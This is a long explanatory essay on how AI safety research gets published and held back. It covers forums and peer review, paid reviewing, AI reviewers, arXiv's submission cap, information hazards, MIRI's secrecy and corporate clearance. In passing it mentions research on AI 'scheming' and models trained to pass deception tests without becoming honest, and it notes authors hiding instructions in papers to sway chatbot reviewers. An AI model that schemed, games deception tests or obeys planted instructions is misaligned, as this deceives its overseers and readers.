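Researchers can publish the same result in several of these forms. Most machine-learning researchers post a preprint first, and Adam Gleave, founder of the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. Peer review comes too late to affect whether people read those papers, but it still affects how much outsiders trust them and whether the authors get academic jobs.

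### Insularity and shared bias

The most serious criticism of the forums is that the people who comment and vote on a post may share its assumptions. If they do, a mistake in those assumptions could go unnoticed however many people comment, and high karma would show only agreement within the community.

Transformer describes a close-knit AI safety community. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where their colleagues are often also their friends or partners. They depend on a small circle of funders. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to assess a stranger from the internet. Such choices save time, but together they leave few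 people with a different outlook in a position to criticise a draft.

Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from inside the same network, which makes it harder to dismiss as hostility. But the article relies on interviews and examples and doesn't measure whether AI safety researchers are wrong more often than researchers elsewhere.

Its most specific example is *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues on research into "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers who hoped to find language often read too much into what the animals did. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they observe that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, that these authors belong to a close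 community which already expected very powerful AI soon, and that worried researchers may be inclined "to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". Summerfield and colleagues want stronger evidence for the risk because they take it seriously.

The comparison identifies a plausible source of error, but it can't show how many of the findings are wrong. The criticism also applies to research papers as much as to posts. Journal review would help only if the editor chose reviewers from outside the community, who may not know the arguments well enough to find the weak step.

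Peer review also comes too late to correct some kinds of groupthink. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". Research in this field tries to work out the exact computations inside a model. Hendrycks attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers associated with them. If he is right, those leaders and grant-makers settled which questions people worked on before any reviewer saw a paper.

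One advantage of forums is that anyone can object in public within minutes, whereas a conference lets a few people object in private. Readers changed one of the logit lens post's conclusions, for example. But this advantage depends on outsiders taking part. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some established academics place LessWrong's users at the peak of "mount stupid", the point at which people know least but feel most certain. The academics best able to correct a mistake that forum users share may therefore never read the post that contains it.

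### Rediscovery, and work that academics can't read

Forum researchers are also accused of reinventing existing methods. According to Transformer, this complaint comes from researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language. They direct it at newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, who seldom take part in the older field's usual conferences. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work in both areas, discussed the tension in a 2024 paper. They wrote, partly in jest, that academics were joining in anyway because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza.

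The logit lens post gives the complaint some support. A commenter pointed out the earlier paper on BERT, which is how correction after publication should work, but this depended on one reader happening to know the paper. A conference would have assigned several reviewers to look for such precedents, though they might not have found any.

Krueger's main criticism, posted on LessWrong in 2023, was that safety researchers outside universities were making their work illegible to academics. He had urged several of them to write proper papers for machine-learning conferences, but they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

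He thought the first reason overlooked people they had never met, some of whom might have useful expertise, at a time when mainstream researchers were becoming interested in safety. He saw the other two as a problem of incentives and suggested that funders make their money conditional on legible work. He added, as an admittedly cynical thought, that avoiding academic publication protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to talk to those already in the area to enter it, and a more skilled newcomer is less likely to show that the established researchers' work was wrong.

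The last suggestion met the most resistance. Several commenters pointed out that newcomers can read a forum post with only a link, while many journals charge for access and use a more cryptic style. They thought a simpler explanation was enough, that people exaggerate how long writing for academics would take because it is tedious. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of their behaviour and the incentives it created, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

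A better objection was that papers take time. One researcher who works on both neuroscience and alignment estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would cut useful research by half or more, especially if it changed which questions they chose. This researcher had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work, yet felt sure that more neuroscientists knew the ideas through blog posts and direct contact than would have found them in journals. A co-author of the Goodhart paper answered that few people seek out readers so actively. He also argued that published papers are a public good, so authors left to themselves will write too few.

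The same is true of posts, so this doesn't settle which kind of writing is scarcer. The answer probably depends on the work. The interpretability experiment has an obvious academic audience that could build on it or show that its result was already known. Few academic reviewers could assess a tentative argument about what future AI systems might want, and turning it into a conference paper might remove whatever made it interesting. About two years after Krueger's post, one commenter thought the community had moved considerably towards academic publication.

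### A study of the field's culture

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the same community from outside. They examined how social, intellectual and organisational practices developed the community and now sustain it, focusing on four activities: building a community online through forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions.

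"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" concludes that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the very long-term future and threats to humanity's existence have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to the paper, recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. It gives the example of an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads the forums and chooses a career in AI safety as a result. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. By then, people in industry and government are also listening to the community.

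The story agrees well with Open Philanthropy's surveys, in which people in such careers gave a lot of credit to student groups and online writing. It also makes the insularity argument more precise, because the people who later judge a forum's research may have learned from that forum what good research looks like. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its findings on how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation.

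Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and did not examine others, such as AI ethics researchers, in the same way, so their study has no comparison group. Particle physicists also have their own jargon, training and informal channels, and few people conclude from this that their results are unreliable. To show that the culture of AI safety produces worse beliefs, someone would have to compare its record with that of another field. In their introduction, Ahmed and colleagues also dwell on the money that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put into the field in 2022, and both the funding and the membership have changed since then.

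Ahmed is a critic of the field. The notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarise her view that the community keeps itself going by reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of this is rooted in American hostility to China. The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power of the online journal *First Monday*. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a passage from the issue arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can publish in mainstream computer science. If that is true, peer-reviewed computer science isn't a neutral standard for judging the forums.

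When someone shared a paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a reader complained that they couldn't find the main point. Academics have trouble reading forum posts, and forum readers evidently have trouble reading academic papers too.

### Bringing reviewers to forum research

Several groups have tried to combine a forum's speed with the careful reading expected of peer review. In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to give Alignment Forum posts feedback as close as possible to peer review. They asked readers to suggest posts and published long reviews under their own names, including one of a post by Daniel Kokotajlo on what vastly more computing power would make possible. The project depended on the three being willing to do slow work for little credit. They wanted to learn whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, given how little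 the field's methods had in common.

ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series, offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer per accepted paper could earn another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary that appears beside the paper's own abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, the total was 2.5 × 300 + 100 = $850 per paper.

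The reviewer abstract is meant to preserve information that is lost when a paper is simply accepted or rejected. In one, an anonymous reviewer wrote that a result about random neural networks was "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful, which a reader worried about rediscovery needs to know. In another, Daniel Herrmann warned that a decision-theory paper rested on strong assumptions and that people hoping for surprising theorems might find its proofs anticlimactic, then explained who would still benefit from reading it. A good comment thread may contain the same information, but a reader has to search for it.

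ODYSSEY's organisers had expected arguments between authors and reviewers over these summaries but saw very few. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies. At the time of writing, the organisers had not paid anyone or asked reviewers what they thought of the scheme. The conference deadline may also explain the prompt first reports, so ODYSSEY is weak evidence that payment works.

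The *Alignment* journal would use both ideas on a larger scale. Its first focus is theoretical and conceptual work that needs closer assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to appeal to a machine-learning conference. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. The Alignment journal has suggested the following starting point for paying reviewers:

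payment = *q* × (100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + 300*a*

where *p* is the paper's length in pages without appendices, *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, *w* is the number of weeks by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline, and *a* is 1 if the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract and 0 if not. Take an excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early, by the person who writes the abstract.

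- The base rate is 100 + 20 × 20 = $500.
- Excellence doubles it to $1,000.
- Two weeks' speed adds $200.
- The reviewer abstract adds $300, for a total of $1,500.

An ordinary review of the same paper, one week early and without the abstract, would earn $600. For a paper of this length, an excellent review earns an extra $500 and each week saved adds only $100, so a reviewer gains little by rushing. For a five-page paper, the base rate is $200 and excellence adds $200, the same as finishing two weeks early. The incentive to read carefully is weakest for short papers, even though a short proof can take as long to check as a long experimental paper takes to read.

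The founders think about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable. They put the cost of producing a typical American research paper at $50,000 to $200,000, so review would add between 1.5% and 6% to that cost. They also note that editors might reward their friends, reviewers might suspect that a favourable verdict pays better, and other academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Many government employees and some foreign students can't accept payment. The journal would let them direct the money to a charity, which the founders admit is a weaker incentive.

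The journal would borrow public announcements of papers under review from the forums, so that any researcher could volunteer to review one. This would attract reviewers who want to read the paper. It would do less to reduce insularity if most volunteers came from the same forums, and the editors also intend to look for reviewers in neighbouring fields. The announcements would also let readers work out which papers the journal had rejected, which might put off some authors.

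In response to an earlier proposal for a safety journal, a commenter argued that funders should instead pay for good reviews on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, because another venue would divide readers' attention. Paid reviews would be cheaper to start than a journal, but they would do little for a researcher who needs a publication that a university will recognise, which is one of the main things a journal can offer.

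The journal *Alignment* had hoped to take its first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. In a later post about its plans for using AI, it was still inviting people to become founding editors, who would decide the acceptance rate, the appeals procedure and the number of reviewers per paper. Its payment scheme and one-month target were still plans.

### AI models as reviewers

Conference reviewing had deteriorated before anyone tried to automate it. The work is difficult, compulsory and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get good reviews from chatbots. For 2026, it let authors and reviewers choose between a policy that bans AI use and one that allows reviewers to use AI to help them understand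 a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper.

Other organisers have used AI openly. The Alignment journal describes a trial at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, in which each of 22,977 submissions received one clearly labelled AI review without a score or recommendation. Producing the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, with the largest gaps in areas such as finding technical errors. The AI was weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and it nitpicked. Nearly half of reviewers said it had caught problems people would struggle to find, and about the same share said it had missed problems people would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation.

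These figures measure opinions, and a long, confident review can seem better than it is. A trial at the ICLR conference in 2025 had a stronger design. An AI system privately suggested improvements to more than 20,000 randomly selected human reviews, pointing out vague comments, unprofessional language and questions that the paper had already answered. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Evidently many of the original reviews had faults that were easy to fix.

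Forum authors can use the same tools. For about a dollar, the researcher who ran the interpretability experiment could have a model check for technical errors before posting, which would remove part of a conference's advantage in depth of review. Human reviewers would still be better at judging whether the result was new and important, the questions on which forum readers most need an outsider's opinion.

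### A proposed code for safety research

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a new code for what AI safety researchers must do before anyone relies on their claims, wherever they publish. He argues that safety researchers have to show that rare disasters won't happen, whereas ordinary machine learning rewards good average performance. The code has eight principles: openness, full reporting of failures and interests, claims in proportion to the evidence, independent attempts to break a result, care of data and code, organised scepticism, records of uncertainty, and separation of fact from conjecture.

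To see how far the field falls short, he examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper end of the 95% range that Navaie uses for the true share is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

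With *z* = 1.96 and *n* = 10, this is 3.84 / 13.84, or about 28%. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common.

However, the measure is rather unfair to new work, because other teams usually replicate a result after it comes out, so the original paper can't cite those replications. A count of later papers and public comments that tested each claim would be fairer. Navaie also did all the coding for this pilot himself, and he presents it as a first indication while a larger study with two coders is under way.

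Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code, giving each 0, 1 or 2 points per principle. A second person scored three of them, and the two sets of scores agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his table gives averages of 0.75 for papers on training from human preferences and 1 for interpretability and robustness. Only the papers on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) scored zero. Explicit records of uncertainty scored zero in every group.

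One of the eight papers is a 2021 interpretability study that Anthropic published on its own website without peer review. It scored 5 out of 16, the same as a well-known conference paper on robustness and above the average for the other two groups. Comparing single papers proves very little, but it illustrates that peer review doesn't ensure the practices Navaie wants.

If a forum applied the whole code to every post, researchers would have to register their plans in advance and, for major claims, arrange at least one hostile replication. The forum would then lose the half-formed ideas that the Alignment Forum's founders wanted to encourage. Navaie reserves the heaviest duties for the most consequential claims and acknowledges that the rules might slow down exploratory work. He also recognises that a laboratory that adopted them alone would fall behind its competitors, so he wants conferences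 and journals to require them for acceptance, and funders to set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. The funding proposal would suit forum research well, because a team could try to refute a post without any work from its author.

### ArXiv's limit on submissions

For many researchers, arXiv has been a middle option between a forum and a journal. It is fast and free, and a paper there is easy to cite. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv announced a new limit on how often people can submit, effective 1 October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

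Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit. ArXiv calls the new rule a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

According to Avasthi (2026), each person may now make up to two submissions per calendar month and have up to three active at a time, and rejected papers count. The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, and telescoper (2026) points out on an astrophysics blog that large collaborations can get around it by taking turns.

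Avasthi objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare. Researchers who use AI can now go from one question to the next in days, and she still considers their work human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. But someone has to look at each paper, and submissions in arXiv's AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years. LessWrong's moderators had the same problem when chatbot-assisted submissions multiplied.

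Few safety researchers write more than two papers a month, so the limit will seldom affect them. But it would hamper one idea from the discussion of Krueger's post, which was to pay someone full time to turn the best forum research into preprints, because one person could now submit at most 24 a year.

An earlier arXiv restriction matters more for forum writing. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. Ordinary research papers are exempt, so the interpretability experiment could still become a preprint at once, but an essay arguing for a research agenda, a type forums publish often, would have to pass peer review first. Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as a paper citing works that don't exist, also face a one-year ban. Times Higher Education's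 *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* explains that after the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Both rules therefore add work for peer reviewers, who were already overstretched.

Submissions did not fall in the first month of the new limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September and another record. The total might have been higher without the limit, but most of the growth evidently doesn't depend on a few people submitting dozens of papers each.

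## Why researchers keep safety work private

Researchers also hold back results that arXiv and forum moderators would readily accept. Some think publication would be dangerous, and others work for companies that decide what staff may publish, under rules a researcher usually can't change. The two reasons overlap in practice, because a company that hides a result from its competitors also hides it from people who might misuse it.

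### How a safety finding could do harm

An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, such as a recipe for a dangerous virus. Few safety findings are so obviously hazardous, but researchers worry that people who understand an AI system well enough to make it safe may also be able to make it more powerful. Safety researchers call work that makes AI more powerful "capabilities" research, and far more people do it than work on alignment.

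Suppose that alignment researchers need *A* more years to learn how to make very powerful AI safe, and that capabilities researchers need *C* more years to build it. The time to spare is *C* − *A*, which may be negative. If publishing a result saves *a* years of alignment work and brings powerful AI *c* years closer, the time to spare becomes

(*C* − *c*) − (*A* − *a*) = (*C* − *A*) + (*a* − *c*)

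One argument for keeping safety work private is that publishing a result helps only if it speeds up alignment more than capabilities. A result that speeds up alignment by one month would do harm if it sped up capabilities by two. Nobody can measure either effect, so researchers argue about which is usually larger and whether an author can tell in advance.

### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

MIRI opened a public forum for research in its field in 2015, but its *2018 update* (2018), credited to its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

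The policy covered a new programme of software experiments, whose technical details MIRI did not intend to share soon. The programme aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, or learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which even the best mathematicians of 1700 reasoned about incoherently, whereas a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought people were just as confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

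Soares could not predict whether clearer concepts would help only with safety, and he illustrated the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, shows how large an error could be but doesn't make computers any faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory doesn't by itself let a computer recognise a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that do, and publishing ideas of that kind could hasten the systems MIRI feared. Because it can take years to find out where an idea leads, Soares favoured long delays before publishing.

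This argument is weaker if powerful AI is close. If existing methods are nearly enough to build it, a new theory has little time to influence them. Soares made this point himself, but his colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AI arrived soon.

Soares's other reasons would apply even to harmless research. Staff reported flinching from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and thinking more freely in rooms and retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared. Explaining early ideas to outsiders also took time and seemed to help them little. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism over hundreds of pages. Most scientists could safely wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned those intuitions into a few equations. However,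 Maxwell was able to read Faraday's work, which weakens the comparison.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors that its work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take effort. Other researchers would also miss insights they could have used, although this worried him less. He still expected MIRI to make faster progress overall.

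Recruitment continued at first. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three additional research staff and forecast six to eight hires by the end of 2019. The policy allowed exceptions. One researcher who joined after an internship at OpenAI announced that their work would stay public by default.

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research programme had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. In 2024 MIRI said it would give priority to policy and to warning the public. Ambitious research often fails, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was to blame. But outsiders couldn't point out mistakes while the work was going on, and they still can't learn much from it. They also can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm.

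### A call to stop publishing

One writer on LessWrong took the argument much further and urged researchers to keep almost all their ideas about AI private, including interpretability results. The writer said that trusted alignment researchers should exchange ideas privately, and that people without access to such a group should keep their ideas to themselves and, if they found that too difficult, stop thinking about AI.

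One writer argued that almost any idea about AI would help capabilities more than alignment, because capabilities researchers have more people and money to exploit it. Safe designs are also fragile, so someone who copies one with a few changes may end up with a dangerous system. Even repeating a public idea can do harm by drawing attention to it. The writer accepted that alignment would be harder if nobody published, but thought the current openness was worse.

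Several readers disagreed. One said that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking under "conditions of paranoid secrecy". The same reader asked how far the rule would extend, since music generators are capabilities research but are unlikely to end the world, and whether Alan Turing should have kept quiet about computation.

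Others thought most posts carried little risk because useful ideas are hard to find and harder to recognise. According to one commenter, capabilities researchers already have more proposals than they can test, and ignore most that lack strong results or a respected name. Another added that people outside the leading companies often overestimate how new their insights are because they can't see those companies' progress. If they are too frightened to investigate an idea, they don't learn that it was ordinary.

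This defence of speculative posts is convincing, but it applies less well to posts with tested results and working code, such as the original posts on the logit lens and activation addition. The commenter who warned about overestimation made a similar exception, advising authors to think twice before publishing a tested trick that makes training more efficient.

Habryka partly defended the call for silence. He distinguished a helpful AI system from an aligned one and argued that tools that make AI more useful in the short term also make it more profitable. Investors then put more money into building powerful systems, while everyone shares the risk. By this argument, a finding that helps sell a model can speed up AI development even if it never improves the model's score on any test.

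### Interpretability as a test case

Interpretability is a good test of these claims because its purpose is to understand AI models. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) examines how it might speed up capabilities progress. A finding could directly suggest a better design or inspire someone else's work, and a good tool could let developers test changes faster.

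They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more efficient. But they found two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's research on "induction heads" was a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a language model that detect a pattern from earlier in the text and continue it. In effect, safety-minded researchers had described a useful mechanism, and others had tried to build it into new models.

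Safety researchers on Twitter were especially worried about H3, a new design for language models, and their reaction was one reason for Hobbhahn and Chan's post. *Interpretability externalities case study* examines H3, and one participant in its discussion thought the case should barely change anyone's mind. Another cited the "bitter lesson", that hand-built structure usually loses to simple methods with more computing power, and listed some exceptions. These included attention, which lets a model relate each word to earlier ones, and layer normalisation, the rescaling step in the logit lens formula. Most large language models use these few exceptions.

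The case that interpretability research affects capabilities is stronger if the term includes engineers' informal analysis. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, on a Stanford University site, credits long study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. It also urges researchers to look for more ways to use analysis to improve models. Some safety researchers fear such improvements as a side effect of interpretability work, while other people in the field see them as a reason to do it.

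The mostly harmless record of past work may also be a poor guide to the future. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it wasn't yet good enough to be much use for anything. Lucius Bushnaq, one of several researchers whose opinions they include, thinks alignment may require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training it, that performs as well as GPT-2. He expects that anyone who understood them that well could also build far more powerful systems.

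One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* doubted that researchers could tell in advance which insights would favour safety, and thought they would often know only years after publication. The commenter compared the problem to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs.

Hobbhahn and Chan also point out that a few findings account for most of the impact, good or bad, so five harmless publications don't show that a sixth, more important one will be safe. Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose 99 posts in every 100 each add a day to the time to spare, and the other one removes 200 days. The average effect of a post is

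(99 × 1 − 200) / 100 ≈ −1 day

Yet someone who wrote 20 posts would have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of never publishing a harmful one. If authors could recognise the dangerous post half the time and hold it back, the average effect would be about zero. If they always recognised it, the average would be a gain of almost a day. The average therefore depends heavily on whether authors can recognise dangerous work, which Soares and the quantum mechanics commenter doubted. Very helpful findings are also rare, and adding one to the example could reverse the result.

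### The case for publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan still think publication is good unless it advances capabilities more than alignment. More people can build on public work, including newcomers nobody would invite into a private group. Authors who know strangers will read their results explain them better and check them more carefully. Papers also help researchers get jobs and bring academics into the field.

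One commenter thought the small size of the interpretability field favoured openness, because a shared interpretability result should make a bigger difference there than in the much larger capabilities field. The writer who wanted researchers to stop publishing argued the opposite, that the larger field would gain more because it had more people to exploit each idea. The larger field can probably do more with a general insight into how networks learn, but a tool for detecting deception mainly helps people looking for deception.

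Secrecy is especially harmful for tools, because they improve when many people use them. A passage that one participant quoted compares interpretability software to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library that thousands of people have improved by reporting bugs, correcting the documentation and adding options. The passage's writer would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for good tools that let everyone look inside their models. In the notation above, the writer would accept *c* = 0.5 because they expect *a* to be larger.

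Two of the commenters disagreed about how much the work of Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the best-known interpretability researchers, helps machine-learning engineers. The one who thought it helped a lot proposed asking leading people in machine learning what others should read to become better engineers, and expected some of Olah's publications to be among the ten most popular answers. The sceptic offered an even bet that none of his interpretability pieces would be, and the first commenter asked for two-to-one odds. The survey would be easy to run and would test one way interpretability might speed up AI development, but it could miss the effect of a single reader with the right idea, who could matter more than a thousand who found an article useful.

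Researchers also disagreed about whether to judge individual posts or the habits of the whole field. One argument was that almost no individual changes the speed of AI development by 0.1%, so a single post hardly matters. But one researcher thought publishing norms as a whole might change it by around 10%. Both claims could be true, since many small effects can add up. However, a norm that slows capabilities research also slows interpretability research.

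### Publishing to fewer people

Authors don't have to choose between complete secrecy and complete openness. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend "differential publishing", which matches the audience to the risk.

| Where the work goes | Who is likely to read it | What the author gains |
|---|---|---|
| A private document | A few trusted people, seldom newcomers | Confidential comments |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | A public audience with an unusually high share of people who care about alignment | Wider discussion within the field |
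| ArXiv | Academics, who seldom count blog posts as research | Academic recognition |
| A leading conference | The largest and most mixed audience | A stronger academic reputation |

A researcher with a fundamental insight into how networks work should first write it up in a private document. Researchers can publish widely when they have found another example of a known mechanism, and usually when they have a new way of detecting what a model has learned. The order of the table isn't completely reliable, because a forum post that spreads on social media can reach more people than a conference paper. Authors also can't take a post back once readers have copied it.

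The small interpretability experiment described earlier would be low risk on this scale. Hobbhahn and Chan think a newcomer's first unsupervised project is very unlikely to do much harm, and advise anyone still worried to ask a more experienced researcher. Neel Nanda says newcomers worry about this far too much. He thinks the choice of research matters more than the decision to publish, since work that would be harmful to release was probably a poor choice of project. Stephen Casper, another contributor, agrees that researchers should often avoid such work. He adds that techniques for making networks easier to interpret tend to make the networks perform worse, which is a reason to share the techniques.

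Publishing safety work can be risky even when it does little to make AI more powerful. If researchers publish every test they have for deception, developers may train models to pass those particular tests without making them honest in general. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore want to keep some tests private. Other researchers couldn't check those tests, so someone independent would need to see them.

Private sharing disadvantages everyone who is left out. Someone asked on the EA Forum whether independent safety researchers could still do useful work when MIRI kept its research private and OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its models. They feared that most independent work had become ineffective. An independent researcher might spend months on a problem that a company had already solved, or study a method that the leading models no longer used.

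The same person proposed a private research network run by several safety organisations. Outsiders could see confidential work if they signed non-disclosure agreements and accepted limits on what they could publish. Bushnaq suggested less formal agreements that relied on honour instead of the law. Either scheme would help some independent researchers, but academics need to publish, and every additional member makes a leak more likely. The organisers would also probably admit people they already knew, which would make the field more insular.

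### Clearance at AI companies

Researchers at AI companies may want to publish but be unable to. According to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind started tightening limits on what staff could publish and post online around 2022, as they began turning their research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said there had still been room for research without an obvious commercial use, but thought it was probably harder to avoid commercial pressure now.

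Another former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, described the review process as an "enormous apparatus". Policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything that might reflect badly on the company. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not whether the work was right. The employee said this affected which projects people started, since few wanted to spend months on something the company might not let them publish.

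A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Uneven clearance can mislead readers even if every published study is sound. Suppose a company's staff finish ten reassuring studies and ten worrying ones, and reviewers clear nine of the reassuring studies and five of the worrying ones. Readers see 14 studies, 64% of them reassuring, although only half of the completed studies were. If staff also avoid worrying topics because they expect a refusal, the public record is even more lopsided, and the studies they never did leave no rejected papers to count.

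These are the recollections of a few former employees, who may be more critical of OpenAI than those who stayed. Nobody has published figures on how many papers its reviewers stopped or changed. But the accounts agree on the motives, including concern for the company's image, which has nothing to do with information hazards.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former research staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month delay for those on generative AI that it considered strategically important. One employee said the company had stopped a paper that made Google's Gemini model look worse than a rival. The employee said it had also stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because releasing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses.

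A six-month delay does less damage than a permanent ban, but it matters in a field where researchers complain that even a three-month wait for a conference is too long.

### Agreements not to criticise

Clearance rules apply to current staff, but a non-disparagement agreement can also stop former staff from criticising the company. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign one with no time limit. They could not reveal that the agreement existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing company shares they had already earned.

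Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI after leaving the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. After the agreements were reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the threat to cancel people's shares and said the company had never carried it out. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the agreements, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

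Soon afterwards, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had used similar agreements, citing private information he couldn't share. In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder replied there that some severance agreements had included such terms, and that the company had begun removing them in June because it had decided they conflicted with its mission. The co-founder added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

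Until the companies changed their positions, readers could infer very little from a former employee's silence. The person might have had no complaints, or might have signed away the right to mention them. Exposing the practice at OpenAI took a journalist and a few people willing to risk their shares, while at Anthropic a short public post got an answer from a founder within about a week. Former staff still have ordinary duties to keep trade secrets, and a researcher who wants to describe an unsafe decision may be unsure which details those duties cover.

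### Redactions and a stock-market listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026. In its filing, the company had warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A listed company has more reasons to watch what its researchers write, because an alarming post could move the share price and because US securities rules restrict what companies may say around an offering. It isn't yet clear whether the listing has changed what Anthropic's staff may publish.

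Former employees continue to speak out. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety concerns, spoke there. Three former employees were among those who told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. Their willingness to talk is encouraging, but it is better evidence that former employees feel free to speak than that current staff do.

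In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It said it would instead give outside evaluators deep access and let them report their conclusions. One evaluator, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, received access similar to an employee's.

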